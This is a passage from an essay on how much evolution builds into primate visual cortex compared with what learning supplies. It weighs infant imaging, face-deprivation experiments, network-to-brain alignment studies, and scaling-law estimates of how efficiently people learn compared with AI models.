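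The evidence that the preference for curves is present at birth is weaker. Arcaro and Livingstone found the expected link between position and fine detail in one monkey at 110 days, and the expected link between position and curvature in another at 186 days. They assume that both links come with the map and are therefore present much earlier.

### Object categories at two months

If evolution had stored knowledge of kinds of objects in visual cortex, the best place to look for it would be the ventral areas of very young infants. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, O’Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) scanned infants while they were awake. After discarding scans with too much head movement, they had usable data from 101 infants at two months, 44 at nine months and a comparison group of 17 adults.

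The infants lay in the scanner and watched pictures that grew larger while nursery rhymes played. The pictures covered 12 categories, with three pictures in each: cats, crabs, birds, squirrels, rubber ducks, dishware, food, towels, fences, trees, shopping carts and supermarket shelves. The researchers left out faces, partly because humans may have special brain mechanisms for them.

For each brain region, the researchers compared the responses to every pair of pictures and recorded how similar they were in a 36-by-36 table. They then correlated the infants' table with the adults'. A high correlation means that pictures that produce similar responses in an adult's brain also produce similar responses in an infant's, even if the infant's responses are weaker overall.

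| Region | Correlation with adults, 2 months | Correlation with adults, 9 months | Reliability, 2 months | Reliability, 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early visual cortex (V1 to V3) | 0.788 | 0.792 | 0.955 | 0.947 |
| Ventral visual cortex | 0.577 | 0.654 | 0.741 | 0.877 |
| Lateral occipital cortex | 0.120 | 0.298 | 0.032 | 0.301 |

The reliability columns give the agreement between two halves of the infant group. In lateral occipital cortex at two months there was practically none, so we can't learn much from the 0.120 about which objects seem alike there. The adults' reliability in this region was 0.957. The scanner signal was about as clean there as in early visual cortex, and O'Doherty and colleagues conclude that the region doesn't yet respond consistently to differences between objects. This fits poorly with the idea that vision develops one stage at a time, starting with simple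 features, because lateral occipital cortex comes earlier in the processing chain than the ventral areas that already distinguish categories.

The ventral areas of two-month-olds distinguished animate things from inanimate ones, but only weakly. After the researchers allowed for size, elongation, colour and compactness, the correlation with a scheme of animate, large inanimate and small inanimate things was 0.198 at two months, 0.552 at nine months and 0.657 in adults. The correlation with a separate scheme that contrasted large and small inanimate objects was 0.089, 0.299 and 0.263 at the same ages. At every age, the brain grouped a rubber duck with the animals. Infants don't show the animate distinction in where they look until about ten months, long after it can be detected in brain scans.

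This may not amount to a category in any rich sense, because the four controls don't include curvature or fineness of detail, which Arcaro and Livingstone think the inborn maps favour. An infant's brain could separate the squirrel from the fence because the squirrel has more curves. The researchers also picked the pictures that gave the strongest and most separable responses in adults, so infants might match adults less well on ordinary pictures. Their confidence intervals are narrow, but they come from resampling pairs of scans, and each infant belongs to many pairs, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

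O'Doherty and colleagues also compared the infants with AlexNet, a convolutional network. They gave it the same 36 pictures and made the same kind of similarity table from each layer. A version trained to label objects matched the brain better than an untrained version with random weights, both at two months and in adults. Another version, trained without labels, showed a similar pattern. In all age groups, the ventral areas best matched the network's deep layers, which carry the features most useful for telling objects apart.

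The researchers take this as a sign that features a network can learn from images are important for explaining infants' responses. This doesn't show that the infants learned them. If training stands in for evolution as well as individual learning, as Zador argues, a trained network would also resemble a brain that had inherited the features.

Two-month-olds have also had a lot of visual experience. If an infant has its eyes open for eight hours a day, it has had more than 500 hours of vision by the median age in this study. Infants' eyesight is blurry and few will have seen a crab, but they will have seen many curves, textures and outlines. O'Doherty and colleagues leave open whether infants learn the distinctions quickly or have them from the start, and suspect a mixture.

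Scalp recordings suggest that the brain starts to represent visual categories later. In *The emergence of visual category representations in infants’ brains*, Yan, Tung and colleagues (2024) used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the head. They showed 45 infants a rapid stream of grey pictures, each for 0.233 seconds, with every fifth picture from the same category. If the brain distinguishes that category from the others, the recording should contain a rhythm that repeats once every five pictures.

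Infants showed no such rhythm for faces at three to four months, but did at four to six months. Rhythms for limbs, corridors and written characters followed at six to eight months. The youngest infants did show a weak response to cars, which is hard to explain.

The two studies may both be right. Yan and colleagues recorded from electrodes over the side of the head, near the lateral cortex that O'Doherty and colleagues found to be immature. They also showed infants each picture for a quarter of a second instead of three seconds, and looked for one strong shared response, whereas fMRI can detect a faint difference in pattern. An earlier fMRI study, *Organization of high-level visual cortex in human infants* (Deen, Richardson and colleagues, 2017), got usable scans from nine infants aged three to eight months. Regions that responded more to faces than to scenes, or the reverse, lay in much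 the same places as in adults. But no region responded more to faces or to scenes than to objects, as the specialised adult regions do. So coarse differences in response seem to appear before sharply selective regions.

Yan and colleagues argue that the order in which category responses emerge reflects learning. Faces make up about a quarter of what infants see in their first three months, while hands make up less than a tenth and become more common later. This fits the late emergence of responses to limbs, even though limbs are presumably as old a category in evolution as faces. But inborn wiring can also mature on a schedule, so timing alone can't show whether the responses are learned.

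### Monkeys raised without faces

Two groups have raised animals without letting them see faces, and their results seem to conflict. In *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, Sugita (2008) kept infant monkeys from seeing any face for 6 to 24 months. When he then showed them photographs, they preferred faces, both human and monkey, and could tell individual faces of either species apart. After a month of seeing faces of only one species, they became good at telling that species' faces apart but had marked difficulty with the other's. McKone, Crookes and Kanwisher (2008) cited monkeys raised without seeing faces, along with the abilities of human newborns, as evidence against the older belief that people acquire face recognition slowly through experience.

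For *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* (2017), Arcaro, Schade and colleagues raised three macaques whose carers wore welders' masks to hide their faces. The monkeys had toys, company and plenty to look at, and could hear and smell other monkeys. By about 200 days, normally reared macaques have four or five face patches, which are small regions that respond more to faces than to objects. The monkeys raised with masked carers had weak or inconsistent face patches, or none.

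The deficit was specific to faces. The deprived monkeys had normal maps of visual space, and their regions for bodies, scenes and hands were in the usual places. Their hand regions were if anything larger than normal, averaging 311 units of scanned volume against 202 in the control monkeys. They looked preferentially at hands rather than faces, while control monkeys preferred faces even before their face patches had formed. According to Arcaro and Livingstone's review, later exposure to faces never brought the deprived monkeys' face regions up to normal strength.

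The results on face patches don't contradict Sugita, who tested behaviour. A monkey can tell faces apart without a brain region devoted to them if its general object vision is good enough. An artificial network can do something similar. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained AlexNet on pictures without faces and found no significant deficit in its ability to categorise and distinguish faces.

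The findings on looking preference do conflict, since Sugita's monkeys preferred faces before they had seen any and Arcaro's did not. Sugita used Japanese macaques and Arcaro and colleagues used rhesus macaques, but *Face processing in animal models*, a review of face perception across species, cites evidence that three-week-old rhesus macaques raised without faces also had a coarse sensitivity to them. Perhaps infants begin with a crude attraction to face-like arrangements, which fades if they see no faces and get all their food and play from hands. That would also explain why the longer deprivation of Arcaro's monkeys had more effect than the three-week-olds' deprivation, but not why Sugita's oldest animals still preferred faces.

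Even a crude attraction to faces could be a powerful prior. An infant that looks at faces will see many examples, mostly at the centre of its gaze, and ordinary learning can use them to shape the brain's face patches. Arcaro and colleagues think that looking behaviour shapes the patches in this way, though they doubt that the preference for faces is inborn.

Some of these regions must come from learning, because their functions are too new to have evolved. Literate adults have a region for text in a consistent place, which illiterate adults lack. Arcaro and Livingstone's review also describes monkeys that developed regions for symbols after training, and people who played a lot of Pokémon as children and had a region that responded to its characters. The inherited map apparently determines where such a region forms, and experience determines what it responds to.

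### Rewired ferrets and people born blind

Experiments that send visual input to auditory cortex are a stronger challenge to the idea that visual cortex stores innate knowledge. Ferrets are born so early in development that surgeons can still redirect the nerve fibres from their eyes. Mriganka Sur and colleagues made these fibres grow into the part of the thalamus that normally serves hearing, so the auditory cortex received signals from the retina. Cells there came to prefer edges at particular orientations and formed an orientation map, though it was less orderly than the one in V1. In later tests, when the ferrets could see lights only through this route, they responded to them as lights, not sounds.

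Auditory cortex had no evolutionary reason to store knowledge of edges, so it must have acquired its edge filters from the pattern of activity arriving from the eyes, through a learning process it shares with visual cortex. This fits the account of retinal waves and Hebbian learning very well, and it implies that much of the prior for edges lies in the retina and the wiring that leads from it, rather than in visual cortex. But the map in auditory cortex was less tidy than in an ordinary V1, and Arcaro and Livingstone note that auditory cortex handles the rerouted input in keeping with its own inherent organisation, so something about the local layout evidently matters too.

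In people born blind, visual cortex responds to sounds and touch, and reading Braille activates the part of early visual cortex that would normally process input from the centre of gaze. This flexibility would be surprising if these areas contained fixed routines for handling images.

Yet the higher visual areas of blind people look surprisingly like those of sighted people. When a blind person touches a face or an object, feels a model of a scene, or hears the name of a tool, the brain responds in roughly the same place as when a sighted person sees the corresponding pictures. Some researchers conclude that evolution assigned those regions to those categories, whatever sense the information comes through. Deen and colleagues likewise take the findings in blind adults as a sign that visual experience plays a limited role.

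Arcaro and Livingstone offer another explanation. Maps for vision, touch and hearing are present or probably present at birth, and they line up with one another. The centre of gaze in the visual map corresponds to the fingertips in the touch map, because both have high resolution. On this view, reading Braille activates the part of visual cortex that normally handles the centre of gaze because both tasks need fine spatial detail. Their account of faces is more speculative. They suggest that the central part of the visual map connects, through intermediate areas, with the part of the body map that represents the face.

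Blind adults have spent decades handling tools and meeting people, so their brains show that a category region can form without sight, but not that it can form without experience of the category. The face-deprived monkeys never saw faces and had very little other experience of them beyond sounds and smells, and their face patches failed to develop. I would need strong evidence from newborns to explain these regions by an inborn concept rather than by learning through another sense.

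### What evolution seems to have supplied

The best-supported prior is the layout of visual cortex. Newborn monkeys have it, it survives blindness, and disrupting the genes that pattern the cortex distorts it. The evidence for local edge filters is nearly as strong, although the genome seems to supply them through spontaneous activity and a learning rule instead of wiring them directly. There is reasonable evidence that infants are also biased in what visual input they get and where it goes, through the arrangement of fine and coarse vision across the cortex and possibly an early attraction to faces. It is uncertain how specific that attraction is and whether it is inborn in every primate.

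There is much less evidence for inborn concepts of objects. The best so far is the responses of two-month-olds, but these could also reflect 500 hours of learning or a bias towards simple features that happen to separate animals from furniture. Scanning infants in their first days with the same pictures, and with controls for curvature and fine detail, would be a much better test. For now, evolution has been shown to put three things into visual cortex that an engineer could copy: local filters, ordered maps and a period of practice on internally generated signals. Convolutional networks already have the first two.

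## What wiring and training data each contribute in artificial vision

Convolution saves even more in a full-sized network than in the earlier example of a 100-by-100 image. A typical first layer takes a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three values per pixel for red, green and blue. It produces 64 maps of the same size, one for each type of feature. If every output unit had its own connection to every input value, the layer would need

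(224 × 224 × 3) × (224 × 224 × 64) ≈ 4.8 × 10^11 weights

A convolutional layer that processes patches of 3 by 3 pixels needs 27 weights and one constant for each type of feature. With 64 features, the layer has 1,792 parameters.

Connecting each unit to only a small patch accounts for part of this reduction. If each unit saw one patch but kept its own weights, the layer would have about 90 million parameters, some 5,000 times fewer than the fully connected version. Using the same weights at all 50,176 positions reduces the number to 1,792.

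V1 neurons have local connections but don't share weights, so in this respect V1 is more like the 90-million-parameter layer. Similar filters may still develop throughout V1 because the same growth rules and the same kind of spontaneous activity shape all of it. xcorr's *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?* (2021), a neuroscience blog post, calls weight sharing a crude approximation of the brain's topography. V1 also devotes far more cells to the centre of gaze than to the edge of vision, whereas a convolutional layer treats all positions alike.

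Sharing weights across positions means a network needs fewer training examples as well as fewer parameters. *Deep social neuroscience* explains that without shared weights, a network might have to see cats of every shape in every part of the picture, so the examples it needs multiply with the number of positions. In a convolutional network, what a filter learns about an ear on the left also applies to an ear on the right. If the picture shifts, the map of responses shifts with it.

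Pooling then makes the network less sensitive to small shifts, but it also discards some information about where things are. A common version keeps only the largest response in each 2-by-2 block, which leaves a quarter of the positions. Moving the cat slightly then often makes no difference to later layers, and each unit in those layers covers more of the picture.

### Networks with random weights

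A convolutional network has all these assumptions built in before it learns anything. Researchers can therefore give it random weights, show it pictures and measure how closely its responses already resemble a brain's.

*Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* (Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner, 2025) tests how well untrained convolutional networks, transformers and fully connected networks can predict the responses of monkey and human visual cortex to the same images. Convolutional networks did well when they combined pooling, which compresses the spatial layout, with a very large number of features. ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study* describes the best of them as "strikingly close" to classic networks trained on images. Adding features helped much less in transformers, fully connected networks, and convolutional networks with parts of their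 design disabled.

The internal weights of these networks are untrained, but scoring the networks usually involves fitting. Researchers fit a weighted sum of a network's units to the brain's responses to some images, then test its predictions on others. With enough random filters, some weighted sum may fit almost any neuron. Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026), in *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, warn that researchers typically fit thousands of model units to each biological neuron, which risks overfitting and may reveal little about how the neuron works. Still, convolution and pooling evidently contribute too. If fitting alone explained the scores, extra features should have helped the transformers as much as the convolutional networks. Wang and Ponce (2025), in their commentary *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, say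 that structure alone can help to explain the alignment.

*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* reports random-weight networks that align with the brain even better than trained image classifiers do. An evolutionary search selected their convolutional designs for this alignment, so brain data shaped the networks through what Zador would call the outer loop. The result is good evidence that a design can produce a lot of alignment without finely tuned weights, which a genome's wiring rules would also have to do, but it doesn't show that every sensible design will.

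Random networks can also imitate some perceptual abilities. *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network* compares rats with the untrained convolutional network VGG-16 on objects that had moved, changed size or rotated. The network's pattern of accuracy came closer to the rats' with each successive layer. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* follows up an earlier finding by the same researchers that face-selective units can arise in a network with random weights. A newborn's preference for faces therefore needn't come from a stored idea of a face, since some random filters will happen to suit the curves and contrasts of faces. However, scattered face-selective units are much less than a face patch, which the monkeys raised without seeing faces mostly failed to develop.

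In *Wiring up vision* (2022), Geiger and colleagues tried to reduce the training that a network modelled on the ventral stream needs to match primate neurons and behaviour. With 2 per cent of the usual updates, the network achieved 80 per cent of the fully trained match. Better-chosen random weights gave 54 per cent before any training, and updating only about 5 per cent of the connections gave nearly 80 per cent. Combining these methods gave about 80 per cent with roughly a hundredth of the updates.

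The better random weights came from a compact summary of a trained network's weights, so their advantage also depended on earlier training. The g-network in Shuvaev and colleagues' experiments did something similar. Training improved the match to higher visual areas most and to early areas only slightly.

### Why a brain score doesn't measure sight

A network can resemble visual cortex without being any good at recognising things. In an extreme example, *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, by the independent researcher Leutenegger (2026), compared a small convolutional network before and after training on 8,000 tiny photographs in ten categories. The trained network classified 75 per cent of new pictures correctly, and the untrained one got 10 per cent, the same as guessing.

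Leutenegger then showed the networks 720 pictures that three people had seen in a brain scanner. For each network and each person, he made the same kind of similarity table as O'Doherty and colleagues. The correlation with V1's table was 0.053 for the untrained network and 0.022 for the trained one. At face value, training had made the network less like V1, although it had also become much better at seeing.

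Both correlations are tiny, partly because the brain data are noisy. One person's table correlated with the average of the other two at 0.051. In August, Leutenegger (2026) reported in *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* that each picture's average brightness alone reached 0.054, matching V1 as well as the untrained network did. The gap between the networks also vanished when he showed them the pictures at 32 pixels across, the size used in training, instead of 224.

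By November he had traced the original result to how he had normalised the brain data. Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, explains that some small volumes of tissue (voxels) gave higher readings than others whatever picture the person saw, so every scan contained a shared pattern. If this pattern stays in the data, two responses can look alike just because both are strong.

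Suppose each picture evokes the common pattern at some strength g, plus a pattern of its own at strength 1 that is unrelated to any other picture's. The correlation between the responses to pictures i and j is then

gᵢgⱼ / √((gᵢ² + 1)(gⱼ² + 1))

The correlation is 0.9 if g is 3 for both pictures and 0.5 if g is 1 for both, whatever the pictures show. The untrained network's table depended more on response strength than the trained network's did, so it matched the brain's table better.

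Leutenegger predicted that leaving the common pattern in would create the same false advantage in a second dataset, from eight people who had looked at natural scenes. It did, in all eight. The table gives the untrained network's correlation with V1 minus the trained network's:

| How he normalised the brain data | Three people, 720 object pictures | Eight people, 515 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | +0.100 | +0.116 |
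| Over the whole experiment | +0.030 | −0.012 |
| Within each scanning session | +0.005 | −0.012 |

The middle row differs between the datasets because all 720 object pictures came from a single session. Averaging over the whole experiment left that session's common pattern in place.

Regression avoids the problem because it fits each voxel separately, so any constant level drops out. With regression, the trained network did better than the untrained one in all eight people. At one typical setting, its median correlation in V1 was 0.395, compared with 0.342 for the untrained network. But two simple maps of local brightness and contrast, which can't recognise anything, did better than both networks, at 0.417. The networks did better than the maps only in an object-selective area further along the visual pathway.

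Most of this evidence comes from one researcher's small network, and 24 of his 88 advance predictions failed, so the exact ranking may change. His correction removes the evidence that training made the network less like V1. It doesn't directly undermine the findings of Kazemian and colleagues, who scored networks by how well they predicted cortex. The case against using V1 alignment to measure visual ability remains, because brightness and contrast alone score so high on it.

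High scores in later visual areas can also mislead. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* looks at how many dimensions the responses to one object occupy as its appearance varies. In trained networks, this number grows a great deal in the early layers and shrinks in the last ones, whereas in monkeys it stays low throughout V4 and IT. A network could therefore predict the responses of many individual neurons while organising objects quite differently from the brain.

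### What training adds to the wiring

*Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) is the largest controlled comparison of wiring and training data. Gokce and Schrimpf trained over 600 networks from scratch, on anywhere from one photograph per category to full datasets of more than a million photographs. They scored each network on how well it predicted the activity of macaque neurons in V1, V2, V4 and IT, and on whether it confused the same objects as primates do.

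Standard convolutional networks matched the neurons fairly well at the start. Vision transformers, which relate patches of an image to one another and have less spatial structure built in, started lower and needed more data before their scores rose. With enough data, all the designs reached about the same score. A network with recurrent connections did best with few training images but lost its lead as the training set grew.

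ConvNeXt, a convolutional network redesigned to resemble a transformer, also started low and needed more data, so convolution alone doesn't guarantee a head start. Gokce and Schrimpf trained ConvNeXt and the transformers with different recipes from those they used for the other models. This may explain some of the differences that appeared during training, but not those at the start.

They fitted curves to the highest alignment available for a given amount of training computation. With C as the number of floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps) divided by 10^13, the curves are

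alignment with neurons = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

alignment with behaviour = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

As compute rises from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, alignment with neurons rises from 0.39 to 0.44 and alignment with behaviour from 0.30 to 0.47. Another hundredfold increase would take them to 0.46 and 0.60, though Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the scales they tested. The limit of 0.48 isn't comparable with the roughly 90 per cent that Feather and colleagues report, because they judge models against the similarity between animals.

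Behavioural alignment rose along with accuracy, while alignment with neurons levelled off. Networks can evidently get better at recognising objects, and confuse them in more primate-like ways, without their internal responses becoming much more like a primate's. This counts against the idea that better machine vision depends on an ever closer match to visual cortex. Yerxa and colleagues note that newer designs are much better at vision tasks but only slightly better at predicting neural responses.

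Adding training pictures improved alignment more than enlarging the networks did. The fitted curves imply that, for the best alignment, a tenfold increase in computation should go into about five times as many training samples and twice as many parameters. Training on handwritten digits hardly improved alignment, and a collection of scene photographs did less well than general collections of the same size. With more training, alignment improved least for V1 and V2 and most for IT and behaviour, much as Geiger and colleagues had found.

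Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3*, found a similar order in the human brain. DINOv3 is a family of vision transformers from Meta that learn from unlabelled pictures. The researchers trained versions of it from scratch and used them to predict people's brain responses to photographs. Averaged over the brain locations they analysed, the correlation between predicted and actual responses rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 afterwards, with a peak of 0.45 at the best location. The match to early visual areas developed first and the match to prefrontal areas last.

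Size, amount of training and type of image all affected the scores. To test the effect of image type, the researchers trained three otherwise identical networks on 10 million images each, one on everyday photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells. The largest models trained on the most everyday photographs scored highest. The researchers also compared trained and untrained versions of seven other vision models, including convolutional networks, and the trained versions consistently scored higher. Kazemian and colleagues' very wide networks therefore seem to be a special case, and ordinary designs need training to reach their full alignment.

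DINOv3 reached half its final score after 2 per cent of its training, but by then it had processed about 800 million images. A person taking three glances a second for eight hours a day would need about 25 years to see that many. A transformer may need fewer, because the researchers fixed the training schedule in advance and didn't look for the smallest number that would work. Even so, this training is not a realistic model of how an infant learns to see.

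The learning objective matters as well as wiring and data. Yerxa and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with three stages, matched to V1, V2 and V4, on short videos made by sliding and zooming a window over still photographs. Each stage had its own task, which was to respond similarly throughout a video but differently to different videos. Later stages did this over larger areas and longer periods. No error signals passed between stages, which avoids one of the least brain-like features of backpropagation. The network predicted the responses of neurons in all three areas as well as or better than networks with matching designs and training images, including one that had learned to label objects.

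### When data can replace built-in structure

Alignment scores don't measure ability, so they can't show whether data can replace the convolutional prior. Vision transformers offer a more direct test. A typical one cuts a 224-by-224-pixel picture into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a list of numbers. In every layer, each patch can draw information from any other, and training determines which ones it uses. The network even has to learn which patches are neighbours. It still has some built-in structure, because it processes every patch with the same weights.

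Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced this design in 2020, in *An image is worth 16x16 words*. When they trained it only on ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled photographs, it did a few percentage points worse than convolutional networks of similar size. After first training on Google's private collection of about 300 million pictures, their largest transformer got 88.55 per cent of ImageNet's test pictures right. A large convolutional network trained on the same collection got 87.54 per cent right and used more computation. The transformers had learned from the data which patches were close together, and some parts of their early layers drew mainly on nearby patches.

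Engineers soon found that transformers could learn from less data. Touvron and colleagues trained competitive ones on ImageNet alone, largely by showing the network cropped, flipped and otherwise altered copies of each picture. This technique also builds in a prior, because the engineer knows that a mirrored cat is still a cat and puts that knowledge into the training data instead of the wiring.

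Convolutional networks also caught up again. ConvNeXt matched the transformers of 2022. A year later, Smith and colleagues pre-trained convolutional networks on about four billion images, and they performed about as well as transformers trained with similar amounts of computation. Transformers have still become the usual choice for the largest vision models. The biggest version of DINOv3, which Raugel and colleagues describe as state of the art, has about seven billion parameters and learned from 1.7 billion images. So abundant data can make up for missing convolutional structure, but having that structure doesn't seem to limit a network much.

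The car-recognition formula helps explain why a prior's advantage shrinks as data grows. At the same 5 per cent risk of failure, 1,000 labelled pictures guarantee an error rate below 7.2 per cent for the learner with 2^100 candidate rules, and below 1.0 per cent for the one whose prior had cut them to 2^10. After a million pictures, the figures are 0.0072 and 0.0010 per cent. The learner without the prior still needs about seven times as much data to get the same guarantee, but hardly anyone would notice the difference in accuracy. If the prior is slightly wrong and excludes the best rule, a learner without it will eventually do better. These comparisons suggest that convolution reduces the data needed for good machine vision but is not essential to it. This fits what Rich Sutton called the "bitter lesson", that methods that exploit more computation overtake those that rely on built-in human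 knowledge.

Internet-sized collections are a poor guide to what a child could learn without much built-in structure. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2024) tested this more directly by training networks, including vision transformers, on about 200 hours of unlabelled video from a camera on one child's head. That is less than half the 500 hours of vision a two-month-old has had. Across a range of visual tests, the best of these networks averaged 70 per cent of the performance of a strong ImageNet-trained network. They learned broad categories and could roughly locate objects. Video from two other children gave similar results.

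The networks still performed well below an ordinary toddler, and they had help from the child who wore the camera. Children turn towards things that interest them, pick them up and look at them from several sides, so evolved habits of looking had already shaped the video. If those habits are part of the human prior, the networks got some of the prior's benefit from their training data, though none of it was in their wiring.

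Newborn chicks allow a fairer comparison, because researchers can control nearly everything the chicks see. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023), Pandey, Wood and Wood raised chicks in chambers that were bare except for one object. The researchers built copies of the chambers in a video-game engine, recorded what a simulated animal saw as it moved around, and trained vision transformers on those images. The transformers learned without labels, by treating images close together in time as related. Both the chicks and the transformers could then recognise the object from new viewpoints.

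This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that a newborn's visual system must contain a special prior for objects, at least for a task this simple. The transformers did have a prior about time, because their training was based on the assumption that what an animal sees from one moment to the next usually belongs together. A self-supervised network also needs a separately trained readout before it can give an answer, while a chick walks towards the object it prefers. One object in an empty chamber is also a much simpler scene than a street full of cars.

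## Whether evolved priors explain how people learn so quickly

Sutskever doubts that evolution prepared anyone for mathematics or programming. If people learn skills that are new to our species about as readily as old ones, inherited knowledge about the world can't be the main reason they learn quickly.

### Sutskever's argument from recent skills

In November 2025 Sutskever put this argument to Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. It has three premises and a conclusion:

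1. Evolution plausibly gave people strong priors for vision, hearing and movement, which their ancestors needed for many millions of years.
2. People also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably.
3. Those skills are too recent for selection to have built priors for them.
4. So people probably learn well because of something more basic than a complicated prior. Sutskever calls it "better machine learning, period".

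The first premise holds for vision, although inherited maps, edge filters and practice signals provide far less than knowledge of what a car looks like. Movement may be a better case. Sutskever says that robots can become dexterous after a huge amount of simulated practice, but that training a robot in the real world to learn a new skill as quickly as a person seems far out of reach.

It is less obvious that people learn mathematics well, since schools teach it for a decade with mixed results. Patel objected that models already do better than the average person at language, mathematics and coding. Sutskever agreed, but said people are better at learning them. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and one who does nearly as well after 100. Patel guessed that the second would have the better career, and Sutskever said that models resemble the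 first. The comparison plausibly describes how models generalise, but Sutskever gave no figures for how many examples a person and a model each need to reach the same level in a new branch of mathematics.

Reading and arithmetic are recent skills, but a new skill can draw on older brain circuits, as reading does when it takes over part of visual cortex. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene calls this "neuronal recycling". He applies the idea to arithmetic too, since infants and many animals can tell larger quantities from smaller ones. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel notes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours. That task is new, but it uses hand-eye coordination, which our ancestors also needed.

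Recycling only helps if the old machinery is general enough to be useful for algebra. A prior towards rules built from reusable parts, or towards causes coming before effects, would help with almost any subject. It would also be hard to tell apart from a better learning algorithm, which evolution must have supplied too. Sutskever's argument therefore works well against a large inherited store of task-specific facts, but much less well against a general inherited bias. He also allows that neurons may do more computation than people think.

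### Two hundred million words against trillions

Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours a day, that comes to about 210 million words by the age of 18, which he rounds to 200 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). He estimates that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the person's total, and 200 trillion is a million times that total.

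These figures don't measure sample efficiency directly, because the two learners end up knowing different things. A frontier model can discuss contract law, organic chemistry and the history of Peru in dozens of languages. Sutskever says that a fifteen-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it much more deeply. Some of the extra data must therefore go toward breadth. A fair comparison would measure how much data each learner needs to acquire the same skill.

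Patel also compares how people and self-driving cars learn to drive. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, and even if the previous 16 years count as training, he thinks Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times more data. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. Waymo's cars have driven around 200 million miles without a driver, or 6.7 million hours at 30 miles an hour, which is about 70 times the teenager's waking hours. At the same speed, Tesla's ten billion supervised miles come to about 3,600 times as many hours as the teenager's. The size of the gap therefore depends on what one counts, and including simulated driving would raise both figures.

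### How much data a bigger network would save

Larger networks generally need less data to reach a given level of performance, and the brain is large. Patel compares its 100 trillion synapses with roughly five trillion parameters in a leading model. To see how much the difference could matter, he uses a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, known as the Chinchilla scaling law after one of their models:

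L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other constants come from fitting the formula to hundreds of training runs.

Suppose developers have divided their computing budget between size and data in the best way. The computation needed is roughly proportional to N × D, so they could raise N by 1 per cent and cut D by 1 per cent at no extra cost. The size term, A/N^α, would then fall by α per cent of itself, and the data term, B/D^β, would rise by β per cent of itself. At the best division these changes cancel:

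α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two together come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. Now let N grow without limit. The size term vanishes, so the data term can grow until it equals the old total. The smaller amount of data, D′, that gives the same loss satisfies

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

which rearranges to

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The saving depends only on the two exponents. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that the original fit had stopped too early, and refitted the formula to data reconstructed from one of the 2022 charts. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) gives another fit.

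| Fit | α | β | Data saved by unlimited parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 8.5-fold |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1-fold |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, 2026 | 0.3511 | 0.4587 | 6.2-fold |

Patel's own figure is about ten, so his point still holds. A brain also has a limited number of synapses. Going from 5 trillion to 100 trillion parameters reduces the data needed by a factor of only 4.5 with the 2022 constants and 4.1 with the 2024 ones. By the 2024 fit, an infinitely large network trained on 200 million tokens would do no better than a network of about 55 million parameters, tiny by current standards, trained on 1.4 billion tokens.

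The answer changes if the starting model is small for its data. Developers often train small models on far more text than is optimal for their size, because small models are cheaper to run. For a model trained on 100 times the optimal amount, the same formula gives a saving of about 140-fold with the 2022 constants and 180-fold with the 2024 ones. This may matter for self-driving cars, whose networks have to fit on a computer in the car. It matters less for Patel's five-trillion-parameter model, for which the optimal amount is 100 trillion tokens, at about 20 tokens per parameter.

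### Why the law may not apply to brains

A person who has taken in 200 million tokens and has 100 trillion synapses has two millionths of a token per synapse. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five training runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because the formula described them badly. Some of the larger models in that group had losses up to 70 per cent higher than models trained with similar amounts of computation. The person's ratio of tokens to synapses is about 200,000 times lower than the 0.4 cutoff.

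The formula also assumes that size and data affect the loss separately. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that this assumption causes the largest errors when one is very large relative to the other. Raising the sum of the two terms to a power k cut the error on their largest held-out runs from 5.2 to 0.7 per cent. This correction probably doesn't help the brain-size explanation. They found that more parameters and more data reinforce each other, which implies that k is below 1. If the effect of adding data alone, or parameters alone, still tapered off at the old rate, a k of 0.5 would reduce the 8.5-fold saving to its square root, 2.9-fold.

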